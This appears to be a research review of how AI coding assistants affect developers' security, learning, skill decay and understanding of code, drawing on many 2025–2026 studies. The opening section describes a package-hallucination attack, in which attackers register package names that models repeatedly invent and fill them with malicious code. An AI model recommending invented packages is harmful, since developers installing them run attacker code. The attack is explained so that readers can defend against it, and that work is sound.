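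An invented function usually does little harm, because calling it stops the program with an error, but an invented package can be dangerous. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name from public registries, where almost anyone can publish. Suppose an assistant suggests that the developer of the stock feature install a package that retries failed requests, but the package is invented. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and she looks for another package. But an attacker who has asked the same assistant many similar questions may have noticed the name recurring and registered it with malicious code inside. The installation then succeeds, and the malicious code runs on her machine.

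The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers then took requests that had led to invented packages and repeated each one ten times. 43% of the names came back every time, so an attacker would have a good chance of choosing a name that models would invent again.

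Those models are now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer names. In the same study, giving a model information about real packages also lowered the rate of invented names. An agent that installs packages itself detects when a name doesn't exist and can correct the mistake. But checking that a package exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name. The agent or the developer would have to check who publishes the package and whether the library's official documentation mentions it.

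Outdated advice can last longer because it often still works. An old protocol version may connect without an error, and a model trained on years of old code has learned from many examples of it. Many agents now look up current documentation, which should help with methods that have been renamed or removed. It helps less with security if the agent looks up only how to make the call. Mousavi and colleagues suggest supplying models with the interface's specification, but they did not test this.

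### When documentation protects

Documentation protects best when developers read it before choosing a solution and can then get that solution to work. In a smaller laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues, the student with the highest score did this using several sources. The student read a password guide by OWASP, a web security organisation, which recommended a hashing method called Argon2id but gave no code. After looking at a Stack Overflow discussion, the student asked Microsoft Copilot for a Java example and used it. This student already knew something about hashing, though, and so knew what to look for.

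For another student in the same study, ChatGPT first recommended bcrypt, a secure method of hashing passwords, and gave suitable code. The student could not get the necessary library to load and asked how to hash a password without adding libraries. ChatGPT then suggested a much weaker method with no salt, and the student used it. Better documentation on installing the library might have prevented this, as might an assistant that repeated its earlier advice.

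Secure defaults can protect developers who don't read the documentation. JSSE checks by default that a certificate comes from a trusted authority, and 41 of the 44 developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues left that check in place. They had to add the check of the server's name themselves, and none of them did. Developers can also turn defaults off. In the Android task, some people turned off the check to get rid of the error it caused. A warning in the documentation can still help at that moment, if the developer or the agent reads it and takes it seriously.

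The same mistakes occur with and without assistants, so AI cannot be the only cause. Code that accepted any certificate appeared on Stack Overflow long before Copilot produced it. In an earlier version of the password study, which predates ChatGPT, every student who wasn't given a security instruction stored passwords as plain text. Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes either. The 14 professionals in the Android experiment completed more tasks than the other participants, but about the same share of their solutions were secure.

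None of the experiments with AI required a group to work from official documentation, so they do not show how today's assistants compare with careful reading. They show that an assistant can increase the number of insecure programs even when each program is about as insecure as before. With Copilot, twice as many developers got their OAuth program to work, and all of those programs had security flaws. More than half of the developers without Copilot had no working program to release.

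## What developers learn when an assistant writes the code

A developer who gets a program working with an assistant may still know little about the library it uses. If the library is new to her, the question is whether she gains a new ability, which is called skill formation. Skill decay, which Bainbridge described in experienced operators, is a separate question. Evidence about whether newcomers learn does not show whether experienced developers keep their skills, or vice versa. Nearly all the experiments with programmers concern skill formation.

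### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin ran the most direct test with working developers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They hired 52 people, most of them professional or freelance programmers, who used Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. They had to explain concepts, work out what a piece of code did and find errors. For example, they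 had to say what happens to a task when another task it started fails. The researchers left out questions that required writing code, because people can easily correct syntax errors with a web search.

The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67% (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which they call 17%, although it is nearer 15%. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI outscored about 77% of those with it. But each group had only 26 people, and the data would fit a true effect anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

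People with AI were not significantly faster (p = 0.391). The assistant still helped some of them, since all 26 finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Others lost time writing questions, in some cases up to 11 minutes in total. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because several people without AI got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints on that syntax in the main trial, and the difference in time shrank. The pilot was small, but it suggests that a few well-chosen written hints can replace some of what an assistant does.

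The trial did not compare AI with reading documentation. Both groups could look up Trio's official documentation on the web, and both received task sheets with starter code, short explanations of the concepts and examples. The group without AI may have learned from the sheets, from web pages or from correcting their own mistakes, and the quiz scores cannot show which. The sheets were a short form of documentation, though, and people who had to write the code themselves had more reason to read them. One participant with AI said, "I didn't read the Trio library intro and code examples as closely".

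The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but their explanation is plausible. Both groups saw working code during the tasks, but the group without AI also ran into more errors (a median of three per person, compared with one), and more of these came from misunderstanding Trio. A programmer who forgets `await`, for instance, gets a warning that part of the program never ran and has to find out why. If an assistant writes the line correctly, she never sees the warning. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators get to know a process through use and feedback, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors, so they could not test the explanation.

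### Six ways of using the assistant

Some people in the AI group did well on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the group's 26 members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
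| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Shen and Tamkin conclude that some ways of using AI preserve learning. They may be right, but this table is weak evidence, because the top row has only two people and a 20-point change in one person's score would move its average by ten points.

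Participants also chose these patterns themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises this problem with trials that randomly assign access to AI but not how people use it. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming fairly well can ask a good question about concepts, while someone who is lost may paste in one error message after another. The four people who relied on the assistant for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they had been struggling from the start. Comparing the more successful half of the AI group with everyone who worked without AI is also unfair, since the more successful half of the group without AI would have scored above 67% too.

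Nine people pasted in the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand, but the two groups had similar quiz scores. Working more slowly apparently doesn't help people learn if the extra time goes into typing.

Of the 25 participants in the AI group whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation and four asked only for code. The average of 50% therefore describes a fairly inquisitive group. Developers who delegate everything may well learn less, but the trial's evidence for this comes from those four, who averaged 39%.

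### Speed, delay and newer tools

This result is hard to apply to a job. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could and paid a flat fee of $150. One participant with AI wrote afterwards that the time limit had changed how much effort went into building a mental model of the library. Developers have deadlines too, but someone who has to maintain the code has a reason to go back and learn Trio the following week. The task sheets also explained the concepts needed for the tasks, and the quiz covered the same concepts. With a poorly documented library, the group without AI might have learned much less, and the gap between the groups could have been smaller.

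The quiz also came straight after the tasks. If the people without AI forgot most of what they knew about Trio within a week, their lead had little practical value.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to make the loss worse, because an agent needs even less from the developer than a chat assistant does. The closest trial does not settle whether they are right. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game, half with an agent that edited their files and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users understood their own code less well. But when both groups had to add features without the agent, the agent users did about as well as the others, helped by the better code they started from. When the researchers adjusted for that difference in code quality, the agent users did worse.

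Balepur and colleagues point out that understanding one's own code is different from learning a skill that carries over to other programs. A student might not remember how the agent centred the page but still have learned as much JavaScript as anyone else. Both groups also had AI of some kind. How much developers learn about a new library while an agent writes most of the code is still unknown.

### The same quiz two days later

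Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, did include a delay. They gave first-year computer science students at the University of New South Wales 30 minutes for three short programming tasks in C. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off, which is closer to how programmers looked things up before assistants. The analysis covered 55 students.

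The students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for those without it. On a quiz immediately afterwards, they scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the averages on the same questions were 39% and 52%. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap came from what they had learned during the session. At the end of the session, 48% of the students with ChatGPT accurately recalled a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it.

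This makes it less likely that Shen and Tamkin's result would have disappeared by the next day, but the evidence is limited. Two days is a short delay, and students may remember more when they have already seen the questions. The quiz also mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions. A student could do badly on the details and still be able to write a similar program from scratch, which nobody asked the students to do.

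Time spent on the material is another possible explanation. The students with ChatGPT finished in 16 minutes on average, while the others, who remembered more, took 24. Bergh and Vassar say their experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of deeper thought. The cause may not matter to a teacher who sets a fixed piece of homework, but it matters to an employer, because a developer who finishes early could spend the eight minutes saved reading the documentation.

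Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. One further student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points until time ran out, and the researchers excluded this student's results because the student never reached the third task.

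In *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, Stokel-Walker (2026) presents the UNSW result as a warning for companies that train junior engineers. The concern is reasonable, but nearly all of the students in that study had a year or less of experience with C. Junior engineers usually know more, and colleagues review their code.

### When AI helped people learn

The best evidence that an ordinary chatbot can improve learning comes from outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI for this scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards. On another test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead of the group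 without AI, which averaged 50%.

Both groups spent the same amount of time on average, so the students with AI learned more per minute. They spent a smaller share of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. As in the Trio trial, results varied with how people used the tool. Students who used it mainly for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it write for them had lost theirs a week later. But only 9% of AI users, probably about seven people, had it write for them, and students had again chosen for themselves how to use the tool.

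The instructions may explain much of the difference between this result and Shen and Tamkin's. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main job was to learn the topic and that their pay depended on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish quickly and paid them all the same amount. People can use a chatbot either to understand something or just to finish a task. The subject matter probably contributes too, because students can pick up facts about gene editing from a clear explanation, whereas finding a fault in a program takes practice.

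*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials outside programming by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total. AI assistance improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

### Courses and years of practice

Over whole programming courses, the average effect of using AI on learning is close to zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of students and school pupils, with 1,069 participants. Overall, those who had learned with AI did 0.14 standard deviations better in exams, a difference that was not statistically significant. In studies that barred AI from the exam, they did 0.06 standard deviations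 worse (95% confidence interval from 0.36 worse to 0.24 better). In studies that allowed it, they did 0.76 better, but those exams partly measured the AI's performance.

The search for studies ended in December 2025, so neither the Trio trial nor the UNSW study is included. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a loss as large as Shen and Tamkin's would be unusual but consistent with the average. Students on a course also know that an exam is coming and have weeks to prepare, so some may later learn what they had delegated.

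Newer studies of teaching don't change this much. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), teachers let students on an introductory course use AI but interviewed them about their code. Average exam scores were between 0.15% lower and 2.4% higher than in two earlier semesters, and none of the differences was significant. The teachers introduced AI and the interviews together, so the interviews may have offset some harm from AI. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 54 people, with a test on new programming problems a week later. All three groups had AI, so the trial compares ways of teaching with AI but can't show how learning with AI differs from learning without it.

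The longest record of measured skill comes from competitive programming. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where users practise programming problems and earn a rating in contests. Because the site does not record who uses AI, Yao looked for a pattern that AI would be likely to leave in someone's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries after a failure.

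Among most users, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. The link was not significant for users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the finals of a major university contest, a stronger shift towards the pattern went with slightly better team scores (p = 0.055). Yao interprets these results to mean that people who let AI replace their practice rarely get through qualifying rounds without it, while those who use it to support their practice do.

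That is possible, but the measure is indirect. A programmer who is getting better will also solve more problems at the first attempt. The shift in practice habits did not closely coincide with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are unsupervised too, so some people may have earned their ratings with AI. An effect of 6% over several years would also be small compared with the gap in the Trio quiz, although the two measure such different things that the comparison is very rough.

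### Whether experienced developers lose skill

None of these experiments shows that experienced developers are losing abilities they once had. The participants in the Trio trial had no previous skill with Trio, although Lenharo's article presents the trial as a test of whether programmers are losing their skills. Many had programmed for seven years or more, but the trial did not test whether AI had affected what they already knew.

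Evidence of skill decay among experienced developers is still mostly self-reported. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on deskilling and found only self-reports and industry data, with no causal evidence. Maier and colleagues list deskilling among experienced developers as a topic for future studies. Vella and Blincoe returned to the same engineers after six months, but they asked about perceptions and did not test what the engineers could do unaided.

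Developers worry that using AI assistants erodes their skills. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, includes posts that describe a collective decline in skill. Some of the worry is about how new engineers will develop skills. One commenter argued that using AI well takes experience that people used to gain by working without it, and asked, "how are we going to get new experienced engineers?"

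A proper test would need a comparison group of developers who keep working without AI for months. Such developers may be hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, sessions lasted only about an hour, yet 35% and then about 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

The best-known measurement of skill decay comes from medicine. Researchers in Poland studied doctors, each with at least 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, before and after their clinics introduced an AI system that flags precancerous growths called adenomas. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The researchers suggest that people who are used to the system become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

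Margondai and colleagues set out the objections. The study was not randomised, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. It covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. Even if they had, spotting a growth on a live image is not much like working out why a program hangs. The study is a reason to test developers, but it can't be used to estimate what the results would be.

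Evidence from other professions is mixed. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers used AI. On a later task without it, the senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never had it, while the juniors showed no average gain.

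Research on pilots suggests which abilities to test first. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who fly with a lot of automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation and diagnosing failures. If programming is similar, an experienced developer who has delegated coding to an assistant for years might still write a correct loop from memory but take much longer to find out why a program has stopped receiving stock figures.

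## How well developers understand code they generated

A developer can understand a program she has just built with a library while learning little about the library itself. Understanding code means being able to explain what it does and why, find faults in it and change it. Programmers who write their own code gain much of this understanding without trying, because they have to decide what each line should do. With generated code, they have to gain it another way, usually by reading the code. If they don't, they build up cognitive debt.

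### From technical debt to cognitive debt

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to going into debt. The team saves time at first, but every later change takes longer until someone tidies up the code. The extra time is like interest, and a team that never tidies its code can find its development almost at a standstill. Programmers now call this technical debt.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, distinguishes technical debt, which is in the code, from cognitive debt, which is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. No one has to understand the whole system, but the members together need to know enough to change it safely, and they need to know which of them to ask. Without that shared understanding, a team can be afraid to change even clean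 code.

Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When she questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. This is one anecdote without a comparison team, and student projects surely ran into the same trouble before AI. Storey accepts that cognitive debt is old but argues that it now builds up faster and is harder to notice, because developers who accept generated code may not form the partial picture of how it works that they would get from writing even messy code themselves.

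She also describes intent debt, the goals, limits and reasons that nobody wrote down. Intent is harder to recover later than clean code. In a common example, a colleague who wonders why the timeout is ten seconds could normally ask whoever chose it, but if an assistant picked the number for no particular reason, there is no intent to recover.

Storey's account doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Tavantzis and colleagues (2026), who reviewed what practitioners have written on the subject, offer a working definition of cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their present or future work requires. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) quotes this definition and applies it to one person with one task. By this standard, a developer who barely understands a script she will delete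 on Friday has hardly any debt. The developer who delegated the stock feature has some, but nobody can say how much until the supplier's server slows down and she has to find out why.

That makes the debt hard to measure, since part of it depends on work that nobody has done yet. The practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues reported that debugging was harder and that knowledge was scattered across teams, but these are their own impressions. Experiments can at least measure how much people understand soon after they finish a piece of code.

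### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, university staff and professional developers on three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each person wrote one solution alone, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining task. Because everyone worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), differences in ability between people largely cancel out. The researchers also varied which task went with which condition.

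Participants did not know they would be tested on their understanding, so they had no special reason to study the code. Both of their solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted faults, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition, and asked participants to find them by reading. Each program the participant had produced contained four faults, and the unseen one contained five.

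| Code | Faults found | Average length of search | Modelled time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Generated by the participant | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for the task, the order and the participant's experience. By that measure, a fault in unseen code took about 2.7 times as long to find as one in self-written code. (A sentence in the paper states this comparison backwards, as if people had been slower with their own code.)

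The difference between self-written and generated code is less certain (p = 0.043). The data are consistent with people taking anywhere from 1% to 38% less time per fault in self-written code. On average, people found about 3.5 of the four faults in self-written code and about 3.2 in generated code.

People still understood code they had generated much better than code they had never seen. If the gap between unseen and self-written code is taken as the full advantage of authorship, people who used the assistant kept about 83% of that advantage in time per fault and about 61% in the share of faults found. They had already spent nearly 15 minutes on the problem, whereas for the unseen program they had only read a description. Differences between human and machine style don't explain the gap, because a model had also written the unseen code for two of the three tasks. One participant argued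 that human code was easier to follow and cited the unseen program as an example, but a model had generated that program too.

The test partly measured memory. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Such memories fade, so the author's advantage might be much smaller a month later, whether the author wrote the code or generated it. But remembering the code also makes an author more useful to a team, and Oertel and colleagues reasonably count both memory and comprehension towards cognitive debt.

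Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the researchers had not planned to analyse the differences. Those who copied more of the task description into their requests took longer to find each fault, as did those who kept more of the generated lines and those who rated themselves as more proficient with AI. Five participants thought that mistakes they had made while programming later helped them know where to look. Shen and Tamkin give a similar explanation for why people without AI learned more about Trio.

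### Ten minutes saved, half a minute lost

Participants finished a programming task in an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. They then spent an extra half minute looking for faults, about a twentieth of the ten minutes they had saved.

However, they also missed about a third of a fault more per person. If each missed fault later took half an hour to fix, the extra faults would add about ten minutes per person on average, cancelling all the time saved. If each took five minutes, they would add less than two. The experiment did not measure how much time a missed fault takes up later, so it is unclear whether they saved time overall. Four faults in one short method is also far more than a developer would normally face, and running the tests might have exposed several of them in seconds.

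Larger programs could change the balance further. A participant could reread one whole method in a minute or so, but in a system with hundreds of files, a developer has to find the relevant part and work out what else depends on it. Three participants saw little or no difference in understanding on tasks this small but expected one on larger tasks. The time saved might also grow with the size of the task, and nobody knows whether it would grow faster than the difference in understanding.

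How often anyone needs to understand the code also matters. A developer may have to return to it every month for years, or may never open it again. The experiment covers a single return to the code, within the same session.

### Building a program with an agent

Balepur and colleagues studied a larger task and a more powerful kind of tool. Their students built a browser game with either an agent or a restricted chatbot, which could not see their code and was instructed to give at most five lines at a time. The students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time.

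To measure comprehension, the researchers had a language model write 12 questions about each student's code. The students answered them without seeing the rest of the program.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if it changed in this way? | 74% | 75% |

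Guessing between two snippets would give 50%, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. That is mostly a failure of memory, and difficulty saying what a piece of code is for would matter more to a maintainer. But the agent users were just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably the ability a maintainer needs most. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. Scores were about 75%, which left room for a difference to appear, so the second explanation is at least as plausible.

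The students then had to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games, all with only the restricted chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent scored about four percentage points higher, but the data are consistent with anything from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

Two opposing effects seem to explain this small difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent users gained about 18 points from starting with a more accurate program and lost about 20 from understanding their code less well. Their advantage can therefore become a disadvantage once the comparison adjusts for the quality of the first version, though 54 people are too few to establish the size of that disadvantage. The estimates of the two effects also rely on correlations. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tools but could not assign comprehension, and students who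 understand their code well may be better at extending it for other reasons. The researchers used a short quiz on web programming to adjust for ability, but it cannot capture all of those reasons.

Among chatbot users, those who knew more about web programming built better first versions. Nearly all agent users did well, and their prior knowledge didn't predict the quality of the program, though it still predicted how well they understood it. Teachers and employers would therefore learn little about an agent user's knowledge from a working program.

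In 79% of their requests to the agent, students just copied the task's criteria. Students who let the agent's changes go through without clicking to accept them averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. Those who approved changes file by file averaged 78%, but there were only seven of them, and they knew slightly more to begin with. Even they scored below the average chatbot user, so reading changes one file at a time may not fully replace writing the code.

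Comments, the form of documentation closest to the code, did not clearly improve understanding either. Agent users whose JavaScript files had a higher proportion of comments scored lower. Perhaps the comments distracted them, or the agent wrote more comments where the code was complicated. The sample of 27 agent users is too small to tell which. One student found the comments useful for seeing where to add features, but said that "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

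The students had a fair idea of how much they understood. Those who rated their understanding higher also scored higher. The agent users recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent. In the Java experiment, people who rated their understanding of a solution one point higher (out of five) took about 20% less time per fault. Developers may judge their own comprehension better than they judged the security of their code in the experiments on encryption and logins. Their judgement is still rough, since 18 of the 33 people who rated both Java solutions gave them the same score.

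### Changing a program that already exists

Professional developers mostly work on programs that other people wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line sports application. One feature recorded distances and the other let users choose a profile picture. Each took about 70 to 80 lines of new code. The students worked first without GitHub Copilot and then with it, for up to 30 minutes each time, and answered questions about the application afterwards.

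With Copilot, the students completed the first part of a feature in about 11 minutes instead of 21, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests instead of 4.2. Their comprehension scores did not improve, averaging 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without it (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions.

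It is unclear from these results whether Copilot reduced comprehension or had no effect. With 15 people, a real difference of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. Because the order was fixed, the students had already spent half an hour in the application by the time they used Copilot, which probably accounts for some of the gain in speed. The same familiarity should have raised their comprehension scores, so the lack of a rise could mean that Copilot reduced comprehension. But the students may also have been tired by then, which would have lowered their scores regardless of Copilot.

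Qiao and colleagues also compared how students with higher and lower comprehension scores worked while using Copilot. After writing or inserting some code, the higher-scoring half went back to look at the code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring half. The lower-scoring half consulted no other web pages, and the higher-scoring half spent only 2% of the session on them. Going back to the code may improve comprehension, but students who already understand more may also find it easier to check code. The researchers did not assign any students to go back to the code, so the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

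*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier experiment by Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues with the same application, found that ten undergraduates worked 35% faster with Copilot. In interviews afterwards, the students worried that they did not understand how or why its suggestions worked, but the researchers did not test their understanding.

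Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) had 21 people modify an unfamiliar application, and found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. According to Oertel and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, some participants let the AI steer their work, performed well only while they had it, and struggled with questions about the code and with related tasks. Some people can therefore understand much less of the code even when average comprehension barely changes, although 21 participants are too few to show much about how common this is.

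### When someone else takes over

If generated code is hard to understand, another developer should have trouble changing it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 76 solutions, about half of them written with AI. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random to extend without AI.

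Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.56), and the data would fit anything from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, had a median of 70% in both groups. An automated score for maintainability averaged 8.49 out of 10 for programs that began with AI and 8.44 for the rest. (The score is a product of CodeScene, the company where Borg works.)

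Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to extend, but they could not rule out a moderate difference. They had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The times are also imprecise, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and many later had to estimate how long they had worked.

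People who used AI added comments in 79% of their solutions, compared with 54% for those who didn't. Four people added more than 2,000 lines with AI, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four, who pushed the assistant to its limits, added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. That program got the second-highest maintainability score of the first phase, but somebody taking it over would have far more to read.

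### The code and its author

These results are compatible because how easily someone can change a program depends on both how clear the code is and what that person already knows about it. An assistant can improve the code while leaving its author with a poorer mental model of how the parts behave and why they are there. Balepur and colleagues apparently saw both effects, which roughly cancelled out when the students extended their games.

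In the second phase of the recipe experiment, neither group had written the code they received, just as the Java participants had not written the unseen program. Any difference between the groups could therefore come only from the code itself. The Java experiment compared how well people knew programs they had just produced, and participants were at a disadvantage when the code was generated. Some of that disadvantage may also have come from the code itself, because eight participants complained of unfamiliar functions or too much detail.

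The students working on the sports application were in between. They added a few dozen lines to a program of several thousand, and the questions were largely about the existing code. Copilot could let them skip exploring that code, but it could not make them lose knowledge they had never had.

| Experiment | Assistant | Code people had to understand or change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Chat with Qwen3-32B, an open model from April 2025 | Their own | Fewer faults found, and more slowly, in generated code |
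| Balepur and colleagues | Agent with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025 | Their own | Lower comprehension, no clear difference in extending the code |
| Qiao and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, model not stated | An existing program they had just extended | Better performance, no significant change in comprehension |
| Borg and colleagues | Mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, October 2024 to January 2025 | Another developer's | No significant difference |

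All the assistants with a known date are more than a year and a half old, and newer ones need much less help. Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off so that it would answer faster. When they gave it only the description of the grade calculator, its first attempt failed all ten times. The students using GPT-4.1 each sent the agent about six requests while building their game. If people learn about a program by correcting and steering the assistant, a model that succeeds at the first request gives them less opportunity to learn. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could also improve understanding, because it may write code that is closer to what the developer expects.

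How much weaker comprehension harms a team depends on who makes the next change. The original developer relies on her own mental model, while a newcomer depends more on clear code and documentation, and the recipe experiment is fairly reassuring on that point. But newcomers can usually also ask colleagues, and none of the participants in that experiment could consult the original developer. If the developer who generated the code cannot explain it, newcomers lose that source of help. Storey's idea of cognitive debt is mainly about this kind of loss, which none of these experiments measured because they all tested individuals over a few hours of work.

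Code quality may also decline over months. Borg and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2026) followed 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor and found that they produced code faster, but that complexity and warnings from automated checks rose substantially. According to Qiao and colleagues, the gain in speed was limited to the first two months, while the added complexity remained. A developer who inherits such a project could have code that is harder to read and colleagues who never knew it well.

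## How developers check generated code, and where over-trust enters

Developers can check code without understanding all of it. The developer who delegated the stock feature can see that the figures arrive and that the tests pass, even if she has never heard of a read timeout. Whether these checks are enough depends on which faults they can find. Most teams combine several checks, and each requires a different kind of understanding.

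| Check | What it finds | What it misses | What a person has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the change | Wrong logic, forgotten cases, unrequested code | Conflicts with code the reader doesn't know, and anything skimmed | The code and its purpose |
| Running it | Crashes and plainly wrong results | Situations that did not come up | What a correct result looks like |
| Tests | Results that differ from the expected ones | Cases nobody thought of, and wrong expectations | What the code should do |
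| Static analysis | Known patterns of mistake, on every line | Well-formed code that does the wrong thing | Whether a warning matters |
| Human review | Poor design, conflicts with the rest of the system | Whatever a hurried or tired reviewer passes over | The code and the system around it |
| AI review | Many faults in logic, cheaply | Breaches of requirements that nobody wrote down | Whether its objections are right |

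### Reading the change

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who program with AI assistants, most of them software engineers. 25% said they read every line of generated code thoroughly before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away.

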